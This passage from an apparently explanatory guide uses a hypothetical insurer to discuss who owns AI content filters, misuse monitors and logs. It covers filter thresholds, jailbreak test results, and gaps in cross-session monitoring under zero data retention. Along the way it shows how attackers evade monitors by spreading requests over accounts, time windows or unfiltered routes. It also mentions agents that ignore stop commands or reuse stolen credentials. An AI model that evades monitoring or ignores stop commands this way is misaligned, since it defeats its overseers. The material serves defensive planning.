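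Cobbe and colleagues describe a related problem that would remain even if everyone felt responsible. They call the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see the *accountability horizon*. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly and perhaps the firms those deal with, but often nothing further. Managing risk properly requires knowing how a system was made and how people use it, and often no single party knows both. The paper analyzes the problem but doesn't measure it or offer a concrete remedy.

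*Position is Power* (2025) describes how several companies in a chain can each add a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that shapes a language model's replies, while seeing only their own. The insurer might instruct its assistant never to reveal bank details, unaware that a software vendor has told the same model to answer every question as fully as possible. The insurer could not then list this conflict among its open tasks. A list of steps that one company draws up alone will have gaps of this kind, so each supplier needs to contribute to the list.

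Suppliers may have little reason to help. Cobbe and colleagues observe that large AI providers control their services after delivery and can change or withdraw them, while their contracts disclaim liability for what happens when customers use them. A provider usually depends on a customer much less than the customer depends on it, so a small insurer may have to accept standard terms. The insurer can still ask questions, and if a supplier won't answer, the insurer should take responsibility for the step or look for another supplier.

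These matters are hard to settle later if nobody settles them beforehand. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, where poor records make failures hard to trace and each participant can plausibly blame another. An unfinished log is especially damaging because it leaves no evidence about the other unfinished tools.

### Stating what a tool assumes

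Safety engineers have long worked with suppliers who don't know where their product will be used. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part before there is a particular car for it, and calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the rest of the car, for example that another computer will check the part's signal every ten milliseconds. The company that later installs the part must confirm that each assumption holds. If one doesn't, someone must change the part or the car.

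When companies divide the development work, ISO 26262 also requires a *development interface agreement*, which sets out who performs each activity and what each side hands over. IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, requires suppliers to provide a safety manual with each component that others will rely on. The manual includes the ways the component can fail, the tests it needs and the limits on its use.

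The supplier of the insurer's filter could do the same on a single page. The page would list four assumptions: the insurer's software sends the filter every message, reply and uploaded document; the text is in English or German; the software withholds a reply when the filter returns "block"; and someone repeats the tests after each change of model. The insurer can treat each assumption as a task and name an owner for it. If it can't meet one because a fifth of its customers write in Polish, it will know before launch that it needs another filter.

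The comparison with cars has limits. A car part keeps its design until someone changes it, whereas a provider can replace a hosted model overnight, and no supplier can list every phrase that will fool a filter. From a page of assumptions, the insurer can learn what the filter needs to work at all, but not how good it is.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of an assumption that stayed hidden. An alert called "AOA Disagree" tells the pilots when two sensors give different readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to a company statement in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*, Boeing's design requirements made the alert a standard feature of every MAX. But the software that Boeing received from its supplier activated the alert only if the airline had also chosen a separate, optional angle-of-attack indicator, so the alert could never appear on aircraft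 without one.

Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017, within several months of the first deliveries. Boeing did not tell the airlines or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) until after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, as AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) reports. An FAA official told Reuters that Boeing waited 13 months to inform the agency, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

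The missing alert did not bring down the aircraft. At the time, the main suspicion was that false sensor data had triggered flawed software, which pushed the nose down in this crash and a second one. Boeing maintained that the alert gave only supplementary information and had never counted as a safety feature. Indonesia's accident investigators still listed its absence as a contributing factor, because the alert could have helped mechanics identify the faulty sensor after an earlier flight. In *737 MAX Updates* (2019), Boeing promised a working alert on all new MAX aircraft and a way for airlines to activate it on their existing ones.

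The insurer's monitor depends on the log in the same way, and a supplier could list the monitor as "included" in good faith while the log is off. The insurer can find out whether the log is on in ten minutes with a test account, whereas airlines could not easily have discovered the fault in the MAX, because two sensors on a healthy aircraft seldom disagree.

### Eighteen cells

Each of the three tools has six steps, so one table can hold all 18 tasks. Suppose the cloud company supplies all three of the insurer's tools, and Weiss is its engineer for the insurer's account. At the insurer, Novak runs the technical systems, Osei leads customer care, Brandt leads fraud prevention, Lind is the data protection officer and Haddad works in internal audit.

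| Step | Filter | Monitor | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on | Weiss: confirm that it is on for the insurer's account | Novak: start the hourly count | Novak: set up storage and start recording |
| Connect | Novak: send it messages, replies and uploads from website and app | Novak: feed it the log for website and app | Novak: record both endpoints |
| Configure | Osei: accept crash reports, block other people's bank details | Brandt: set the hourly limit and a separate one for brokers | Lind: decide what to record and how long to keep it |
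| Staff | Osei: have someone call customers in distress | Brandt: have someone answer alerts day and night | Lind: decide who searches it after a complaint |
| Test | Haddad: send messages that it should block | Haddad: open thirty-one files | Haddad: look for his own test messages from website and app |
| Maintain | Novak: recheck after a new model or type of upload | Novak: recheck after any change to the log | Novak: recheck after any new route |

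The cloud company supplied every tool in the table, but the insurer's staff are responsible for 17 of the 18 cells. If the insurer bought the chat as finished software, the vendor could take over switching on, connecting and maintaining the tools, which account for nine cells. The insurer would still have to configure, staff and test them. Haddad does the testing because he didn't configure any of the tools and has no reason to hope for a particular result.

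A blank cell in the table can make other steps useless even when those steps have owners. If nobody is responsible for connecting the log to the app, Brandt's monitor will miss everything that happens in the app, even if he chooses a sensible limit and finds staff for every night. Small lapses also add up. If each step had a 95% chance of being completed by its owner, independently of the others, the chance that all 18 steps were complete would be $0.95^{18}$, or about 40%.

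Naming two people in a cell can be less safe than naming one. Suppose Brandt would answer 90% of alerts alone. If he shares the job with Novak, and each answers only half of the alerts because he expects the other to take the rest, the chance that neither answers is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, instead of 10%. Two owners do better than one only if each still answers more than about 68% of the alerts. A deputy who takes over after ten minutes without an answer avoids this problem, because only one person is responsible at a time. When two people own a setting, they can also undo each other's changes. For example, Osei makes the filter less sensitive after complaints about blocked crash reports, Novak restores the old level because he thinks the change was an error, and neither knows which setting is in force.

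The table names people because a task can be missed within a department, just as it can between companies in a supply chain. An entry that said only "IT" would be nearly as uninformative as a blank one. *No One to Blame* (2026), which sorts the conditions that make AI accountability impossible into nine categories, covers both gaps between organisations and responsibility shared among teams or levels of one organisation.

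The table can also name the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents with automated systems and found that responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. EPIC, an organisation for applied ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Suppose Brandt gives the night alerts to a call-centre worker who can't lock an account and has no number for anyone who can. If a thief then opens 400 files before dawn, the record will show that the worker received the alert at ten past two and did nothing, and the table will list her name under Brandt's as the person on duty. The insurer should therefore name someone in a cell only if that person has the access, time and authority to do the job.

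Novak holds eight of the 18 cells, more than anyone else. This is convenient while he is there, because he knows how the tools depend on one another. When he leaves, all eight will become empty, and the tools will probably keep running well enough that nobody notices. The insurer can prevent this by barring his manager from closing his accounts until each of his cells has a new name.

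## Configuring filters

Osei, who runs customer care at the insurer, has to make its filter accept crash reports and block other people's bank details. No standard filter comes with those two settings. Osei instead gets a list of harm categories, a threshold for each, and several choices about which text the filter checks.

### From a score to a decision

Most filters on sale contain a classifier trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. The classifier scores each message in every category. If a score reaches a threshold, the filter either blocks the message or labels it, which means that the message goes through with a note that the insurer's software can act on. Anything below the threshold passes.

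Suppliers' scores measure different things. Microsoft rates how severe the content is, on four levels from safe to high, while AWS rates how likely it is that the content belongs in the category. If a customer writes "I know where your adjuster parks", the message may be a severe threat, but a classifier can't be confident that it is one. "You idiots" is certainly an insult, but a mild one. OpenAI's moderation service returns a number between 0 and 1, and an answer on Microsoft's support forum, *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, warns against treating it as a probability. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such messages are harmful, so Osei can find a sensible threshold only by trying several on the insurer's own messages.

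The same setting name can have opposite effects on different platforms. Setting a filter's strength to HIGH on AWS makes it block more, but setting the severity threshold to High on Microsoft's platform makes it block less, because only the most severe content reaches the threshold. An engineer who moves the insurer from AWS to Microsoft and keeps the setting at "High" would switch from the strictest setting to the loosest.

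Microsoft's documentation adds to the confusion. Its page on content filters correctly calls blocking low, medium and high severity content the strictest configuration, but its newer overview of guardrails, the company's name for sets of such checks, labels the same behaviour "Least restrictive". A third page advises customers to start with "higher severity thresholds" and adjust downward, which, taken literally, means starting with the setting that lets the most through. Osei should ignore the labels and send a message of medium severity to see whether the filter blocks it.

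### The arithmetic of a threshold

A filter's *recall* is the share of harmful items it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items it flags. The insurer's filter catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages that arrive each day, a recall of 90%. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct.

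Osei could demand stronger evidence before the filter acts. Suppose this higher cut-off lowers recall to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.1%.

| Per day | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 999 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 41% |

The lower cut-off catches 20 more harmful messages and flags about 900 more harmless ones, or about 45 for every extra catch. It is the better choice if missing one harmful message is more than about 45 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one. That is easily true of a reply that encourages suicide but not of a rude word, so each category should have its own cut-off.

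She could also use both cut-offs, blocking everything above the higher one and labelling what falls between them. The labelled group would hold 20 harmful messages and about 900 harmless ones. Spending a minute on each would take someone at the insurer about 15 hours a day. Labelling is also not available everywhere. Microsoft's filters can label without blocking when they check a model, but Microsoft's overview lists only blocking for agents.

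The share of correct flags is low mostly because harmful messages are rare. In a supplier's test on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, the same filter would catch 900 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag ten of the harmless ones, and the supplier could truthfully advertise that 99% of its flags are right. Osei should therefore ask for the filter's recall and false positive rate, and use the insurer's own traffic to work out what share of flags would be correct.

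These figures assume that all traffic passes through the filter. If 10% of it bypasses the filter, a recall of 90% falls to 81%. If the insurer forgot to connect its phone app, which carries 20% of the messages, recall would be 72%. Both results assume that harmful messages are spread evenly across the routes, but people who want to misuse the assistant will look for the unfiltered one.

### Categories

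Microsoft rates personal accounts of violence, without violent intent, as low severity, and graphic descriptions of violence and death as medium. By default, its filter blocks medium and above. Most crash reports would pass, but a widow's detailed account of a fatal collision might not. Osei could raise the threshold for violence so that the filter blocks only high severity. But medium also covers requests for instructions on how to hurt someone, so those would pass too. Microsoft lets deployers set different thresholds for prompts and replies, so Osei can solve much of the problem by raising the threshold for what customers send and leaving the one for the assistant's replies unchanged.

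None of Microsoft's default categories covers bank details. Osei would have to add Microsoft's separate check for personal information, which is still in preview. Such a check can recognise an account number, but it can't distinguish a customer's own number from his neighbour's.

Microsoft's example of a low-severity message about self-harm comes from a person who struggles with such thoughts after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The filter lets that message through by default. It blocks a message about wishing to die, which counts as medium severity, and returns an error to the insurer's software. Unless Novak, who runs the technical systems, has written code for this case, a customer in distress will see a technical fault. According to *Guardrails*, a triggered check in Google Cloud's product for building conversational agents can instead produce a fixed answer, hand the conversation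 to another agent or generate a reply from instructions. The insurer could use a fixed answer with a crisis line's number and alert the team that calls customers.

### Documents, languages and streamed text

By default, Microsoft's filter checks the latest user message for the main categories. Someone who spreads a harmful request over five harmless-looking messages may get past it, which is one reason to have a monitor as well.

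Filtering uploaded letters takes extra work. Microsoft has an optional check for instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, but the application must put tags around the document so that the check can find it. The application should also convert special characters and line breaks to a standard form. If Novak turns on the check but forgets the tags, the settings will show the check as on, but it won't check any documents.

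Filters also add a delay, which Microsoft estimates at 50 to 100 milliseconds for each point where they run. Checking an agent at all four points (the user's message, the request to other software, what that software returns, and the reply) therefore adds 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. That is a small delay for a customer with a claim, but a team that wants a faster chat may be tempted to drop the two middle checks. The claims files would then reach the assistant unchecked, because they arrive in what the other software returns.

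Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing. Suppose a fifth of the insurer's customers write in Polish, and recall is 60% in Polish and 90% in every other language. Overall recall would be 84%, only six points below the rate in the other languages, but the filter would miss harmful messages four times as often in Polish.

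Many chat assistants *stream* their replies, showing text as the model produces it, so a filter has to check a reply that isn't finished. By default, AWS holds back each piece of text until the filter has checked it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). Microsoft's default is the same, but its *Content streaming* also describes an asynchronous mode in which text appears before the filter has checked it. A warning may arrive up to about 1,000 characters late, by which time a customer could have read a neighbour's name, address and account number. Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, such as the insurer's.

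### When the filter itself fails

A filter can crash or take too long to answer. When that happens, a system that *fails open* lets traffic continue unchecked, and one that *fails closed* stops it. Microsoft's documentation from November 2025 describes a filter that fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes and returns a success code, with an error message inside the filter results. Novak's software has to check for that message, or nobody at the insurer will know that the request wasn't filtered.

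TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that sits between applications and AI models, offers three filter modes. The first blocks traffic if the filter fails, the second enforces the filter but lets traffic through if it fails, and the third only records violations. TrueFoundry suggests starting with the recording mode, moving to the second, and using the first where a company needs strict compliance. This order makes sense because a company can find false positives before they annoy its customers, but if the company never leaves the recording mode, its filter won't block anything.

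In an average half-hour the insurer receives about 2,080 messages, of which two are harmful. If the filter fails for that long, failing open would let both harmful messages through, and failing closed would leave all the messages unanswered. The insurer could also set different rules for different tasks, so that the assistant keeps answering questions about opening hours but refuses to open claims files until the filter is working again.

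### What suppliers switch on, and who may switch it off

Microsoft is the strictest of the large suppliers about weakening its filters. A customer can raise the thresholds itself but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off or have them only label content. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, have to contact the company to get its extra filters, which *API Safeguards Tools* describes as free software that detects potentially harmful prompts in real time. Microsoft's filters therefore protect even customers who never read the documentation, while Anthropic customers who don't read it get only the protections that the company runs on its own servers.

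Companies that buy finished software may have a much simpler choice. The workplace chat service Slack has three levels for the content filters on its AI features. "Default" is meant to block attacks on the model, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity. "Maximum" adds protection against profiling employees, such as asking about their performance. "None" removes these filters but leaves Slack's other safeguards in place. Only "Maximum" includes the filter meant to stop a manager from asking the assistant to rank staff, though an employer might reasonably assume that the default does too.

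On Bedrock, these filters do nothing until a customer creates a guardrail and attaches it to their traffic. According to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, the customer can set the filter strength for each category and choose whether to block content or only detect it. The cloud-management company Turbot, in *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, lists the console's default strengths as medium for five harm categories and high for attacks on the model.

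| Tool | On without action | What the customer may weaken | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Four harm categories at medium severity, for prompts and replies; checks for jailbreak attempts and protected material | Thresholds, up to blocking only high severity; with approval, all blocking | Customer for thresholds; Microsoft for turning blocking off |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | None of these filters | Strength of each category, down to NONE; the check on prompts | Customer |
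| Google Gemini | Fixed protections against core harms; adjustable filters are off | Adjustable filters only | Customer |
| OpenAI moderation service | No check until the customer's software calls it | Everything, since the customer decides what to do with the scores | Customer |
| Anthropic's extra filters | None of these filters | Whether to have them | Customer, by contacting Anthropic |
| Slack | "Default" level | Filters down to "None"; other safeguards stay | Workspace or organisation owners and admins |

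In most rows the supplier leaves the decision to the customer, so the customer needs its own rule about who may make it. On Microsoft's platform, creating or editing a guardrail requires the role of account owner or higher. But a programmer can name a different guardrail in an individual request, and it overrides the model's guardrail. If the insurer once created a loose guardrail for experiments, the contractor who built the phone app could be using it for all 20,000 daily app messages while the settings page shows the strict one. An organisation can set minimum controls for its model deployments across a whole Microsoft subscription. The insurer should do this, and delete the loose guardrail once the experiments are over.

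### The Kumma bear

A general-purpose model can be badly suited to a particular use, such as a children's toy. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG published tests of toys that talk to children through AI chatbots. One was Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. It told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, explained how to light a match, and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. PIRG found that the toys' safeguards tended to weaken in longer conversations.

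OpenAI's policy prohibited developers from using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's later guide for developers, repeats the rule and makes them responsible for their users' compliance with the law. After PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy took its toys off sale, announced a safety review, and began selling Kumma again before the end of the month.

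A standard filter might have stopped the sexual talk, but probably not the directions to the matches. "They're usually in a kitchen drawer" is a helpful answer to an adult, and none of the usual categories covers it. Only the toy maker knew that the person asking might be four years old, so it had to define that harm and test for it. But OpenAI could also have asked a company selling talking bears for proof of such tests before giving it access, since suspending the company afterwards did nothing for the children who already had the toy.

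OpenAI has since released written safety policies for use with gpt-oss-safeguard, its downloadable classifier, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers*, they cover dangerous activities, romantic or violent role play, graphic violence and sexual content, harmful body ideals, and age-restricted goods. The first three or four resemble the problems found with Kumma. But OpenAI wrote the policies for teenagers, so a toy maker would still have to adapt them for small children, run the classifier and connect it to the toy.

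In November 2026 OpenAI added tools against child sexual abuse material, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The main one for other organisations is a classifier that gives images a risk score, so that reviewers can look at the most suspicious first. Older tools compare images with a database of known abuse material, which doesn't work for new images. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI also announced guidance for developers, and warnings and 24-hour suspensions for users of its own chatbot, ChatGPT.

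According to *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's moderation service is no substitute for dedicated detection of this harm, and its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. If the insurer accepts photographs of damaged cars, it can also receive an illegal image, which that category would not detect. The guide also advises developers to link every upload to a user, register with the authorities that receive reports, and decide in advance who reviews urgent cases.

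### How well filters perform

OpenAI's new classifier reportedly flagged 48% fewer images than the existing system while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, which is consistent with the first figure, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises the share of correct flags by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. This is an improvement for reviewers who have to look at the images. Kumari attributes the result to internal evaluations, whereas The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) attributes it to early testing with partners. The comparison doesn't give the classifier's recall, because both systems could be missing many of the same images.

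Anthropic published a more detailed evaluation in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company wrote rules about which content to allow and forbid, mainly concerning dangerous weapons, and used a model to generate training examples from them. It then tested the filters on 10,000 machine-written *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The filters reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and they required about 24% more computing power.

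An increase of 0.38 points would mean 380 more refusals a day for the insurer, which is tolerable for a filter that blocks help with chemical weapons but annoying for one that blocks swearing. The 4.4% probably understates how often determined attackers would succeed, because they adapt when a prompt fails. Anthropic later invited the public to try to break a version of the system, and four of 339 participants got through all eight levels. The result also depends on the harm being narrow and well described. A filter can be very good at that one task, but Osei can't use the result to predict how well a general filter will handle Polish insurance claims.

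### What a proof about perfect filters shows

Better engineering can reduce these errors, but for some rules it can't remove them all. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove this in an early preprint, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They call a filter *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A rule is *decidable* if some algorithm can always determine, in finite time, whether a text breaks it. For a model that can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable.

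If an algorithm can decide the rule, a filter can run that algorithm and be exact. Conversely, anyone with an exact filter could use it to build an algorithm that decides the rule. To find out whether a given text breaks the rule, the algorithm would try prompts and random choices in order until the model produces that text, and then check whether the filter blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce every text. An undecidable rule therefore can't have an exact filter.

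For an undecidable rule, every filter also makes infinitely many errors. If a filter made only finitely many, one could list and correct them all to get an exact filter. So a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, but rules that forbid all false statements, or all programs that do something harmful when run, are undecidable in general. The underlying results go back to Gödel and Turing in the 1930s, and the preprint mainly states precisely what they mean for filters.

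Filters can still work despite this theorem. It concerns how many texts a filter gets wrong, not how often those texts occur. Infinitely many errors could all be on texts that no customer will see, and Amer and colleagues say that they prove no minimum average error. The theorem also assumes outputs of unlimited length. If the insurer limits replies to 2,000 characters, there are finitely many possible replies, so an exact filter exists in principle, though nobody could build it by listing them all. The theorem doesn't explain the insurer's ten missed messages a day, which come from an imperfect classifier and its threshold.

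The theorem is more useful for writing contracts. If harm is defined by meaning or effect, a supplier can't guarantee in general that its filter will "never" let harmful content through. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules for filters state a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it applies to and the kind of attacker it assumes. The insurer could require at least 90% recall and a false positive rate below 1% on messages like its customers', in each language they use.

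They also show that exact enforcement remains possible for some actions, if a system can observe each action and stop it before it happens. This suggests a better way to protect the neighbour's bank details. Novak can make the claims system block access to any file that the logged-in customer has no right to open, which the system can check with a simple lookup. The filter would still have to deal with threats, insults and despair, but it would no longer have to determine whose account number appears in a reply.

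## Connecting monitors and answering their alerts

A lookup that stops customers from opening files they have no right to see doesn't stop a thief with a broker's password, because the broker is allowed to open those files. To catch the thief, the insurer depends on its monitor, which analyzes many requests together.

Model providers have the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, as well as agents that continue after a user tells them to stop. In September 2026 Anthropic documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent in that operation delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials across sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity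 without retaining your data*.

### Why a monitor needs stored data

Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and attackers send a certain kind of request three times as often as honest users do. After one such request, the odds that the sender is an attacker are only 3 to 100,000, and no sensible filter would block him. After ten, the odds are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, to 100,000, which is a probability of about 37% and well worth investigating. If an attacker spreads the ten requests evenly over five accounts and nobody links them, each account has two requests and odds of 9 to 100,000. This calculation exaggerates the benefit of combining requests because it treats them as independent, when an honest project also produces many similar requests. But a system that keeps no record of requests after checking them gets none of this benefit.

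How much a monitor must store depends on what it has to detect. The insurer's monitor can count opened files using only the account, the time and the file number, but a monitor usually needs the text of twenty questions about a hospital's network to judge whether together they amount to an attack. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record of it.

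### The 2026 dispute over retention

That requirement conflicts with *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often insist on it.

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to spot new kinds of cyberattack. It said it would not train models on the data. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz cites a report in which the company predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the policy and that it could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

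Customers objected. Many accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets another firm hold its data has to notify its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. The insurer would have had to do this for its claims files, including medical reports.

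On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across interactions without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the preview with Anthropic's June rule. On 1 September Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which stores the data in the customer's cloud account. EFS entered public beta on 23 November. The June rule still applied to non-enterprise users of the models it covered after the September announcement, according to Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed*.

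In its September announcement, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. Help Net Security reports that the older safeguards for such customers screen each request separately, and Anthropic's announcement describes no interim substitute that would have linked requests. These customers therefore seem to have had no cross-session monitoring of content by Anthropic for at least the 83 days between the announcement and the beta, and for longer if they did not join the beta on its first day.

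Anthropic may have watched other signs, such as sudden jumps in an account's traffic, and many of the customers were large banks with security teams. Still, the company had justified the June rule by arguing that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is "not sufficient". By that argument, the interim customers were under-protected against the attacks that had worried Anthropic. OpenAI's customers with zero data retention were in a similar position until they received Private Safety Processing, since OpenAI says its existing checks for them evaluate each interaction individually.

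A deployer could easily have missed the change. If the insurer's assistant had run on Fable 5.1 that autumn, the insurer would have received better privacy terms, and the chat would have looked the same. The only check across messages would have been the insurer's own count of opened files, which doesn't cover the phone app.

### How Anthropic's system works

Organisations have to apply for access, and Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that completing the form does not guarantee it. In the September design, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are all opt-in, so a customer that is granted access and changes nothing may not have the arrangement it read about.

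The customer then supplies storage, currently Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, with support for Microsoft's platform due later. Each prompt and response goes to that storage, and Anthropic and its cloud partners delete their temporary copies. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, adds that the records can include the model's reasoning. According to Metz, customers still have to keep prompts and responses for 30 days.

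**Keys and permissions.** The customer holds the encryption keys, sets the access policies and keeps the audit log, which shows who opened the storage and when. The scanning software needs to read the records, so the customer must grant it access and maintain that access.

Anthropic's software scans the stored data for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, told Metz that these are occasional 15-minute scans. The software looks at a rolling window of traffic, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has not said how long the window is. If it were seven days, an attacker who sent one request every eight days would never have two in the same window. Sending five requests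 would take 32 days, which is slow but plausible for someone planning a large theft.

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a record that Anthropic calls a *Safety Case*. (In safety engineering, the same term means a written argument that a system is safe.) The record contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The customer can retrieve the record from storage or through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and send it to the system its security team already uses to handle alerts.

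Anthropic also receives an alert and can see data about the monitoring, but not the conversations. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer's own team has to review the flagged transcripts and report back. The deadline on Anthropic's own platform is seven calendar days.

It is less clear how the team gets from a transcript's number to readable text. Exame reports that the safety records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. There may be a tool for opening single transcripts, or the team may have to look up the conversation in the insurer's own log. The insurer should find out which before the first case arrives. If the team has to use the log, it would not be able to read conversations from the phone app, because the insurer never recorded them.

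On Amazon Bedrock and on Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data stays within that company's environment. This is convenient for the insurer, which already has a contract with its cloud company, but the same company then supplies the hosting, the monitoring and much of the evidence that the monitoring works. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout says that customers in this position still need ways to test whether the controls work as intended. She also says that large companies run agents on several clouds and need to oversee them together. Monitoring each cloud separately could miss a thief who uses the same stolen identity on two of them, because the activity might look harmless on each.

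According to Abdullahi, EFS doesn't cover code-execution containers, files uploaded through the Files API, results of batch jobs, sessions of Anthropic's managed agents, or workspaces set up for the US health privacy law HIPAA. If the insurer's assistant receives claimants' letters through the Files API, EFS doesn't cover the stored letters. It also doesn't cover the results of a nightly batch job that summarises claims. The settings page could therefore correctly show that EFS is on even though it doesn't cover the insurer's most sensitive documents.

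### How OpenAI's system works

OpenAI's design also begins by keeping the customer's content on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was developing a second option, in which it stores the content but encrypts it with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems then look for patterns across related interactions.

When they find one, OpenAI receives a signal giving the category and severity of the activity, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can use its signal to decide whether to take action against the account. Even then, its staff don't see the content, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. The customer investigates with its own records and can choose to share some of them to appeal or explain legitimate work.

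OpenAI promised to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) confirms that the rollout began that month. By late November, the product page listed zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as one of two parts of a business package called Private Intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026). The white paper does not seem to have appeared. Without it, customers can't check how the system decides which interactions are related, how far back it looks, or how often it is wrong.

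Private Inference, the other part of the package, is in early testing with a small group of customers. It processes prompts inside isolated hardware, so in theory not even OpenAI's engineers can read them while the model is running (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). If it works, OpenAI will be even less able to investigate misuse itself.

OpenAI's zero data retention has exclusions too. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* reports that stored conversations, files, batches and several other features follow different rules, and that data sent to outside services falls under those services' policies. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask what "zero retention" covers, including whether it applies to logs, metadata and safety signals.

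### Who holds the alert, the evidence and the power to act

In August, Gogia told CBINEWS that the two companies disagreed about evidence. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. EFS has since moved Anthropic most of the way to OpenAI's position.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
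|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Anthropic | Customer gets the Safety Case; Anthropic gets an alert without content | Customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Evidence | Anthropic's storage | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys |
| Review of the content | Anthropic | Customer, which reports back | Customer, which may share content to appeal |
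| Power over the customer's users and passwords | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Power over access to the model | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The last row has changed least. Anthropic says it can steer or stop a model's replies and act against whole accounts, and EFS leaves its usage policies and real-time safeguards in force. Both providers can therefore still cut off a customer, but they now must decide with much less information.

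Suppose the insurer hires a firm to test its defences, and the testers use the assistant to look for weak points in the claims system. This looks like an attack to an automated monitor. A provider that sees only "cyber, high severity" might suspend the account, which would leave 100,000 messages a day unanswered. To get the account back quickly, the insurer might have to hand over the transcripts it wanted to keep private. The insurer can reduce this risk by warning the provider before a test and deciding in advance who may release transcripts.

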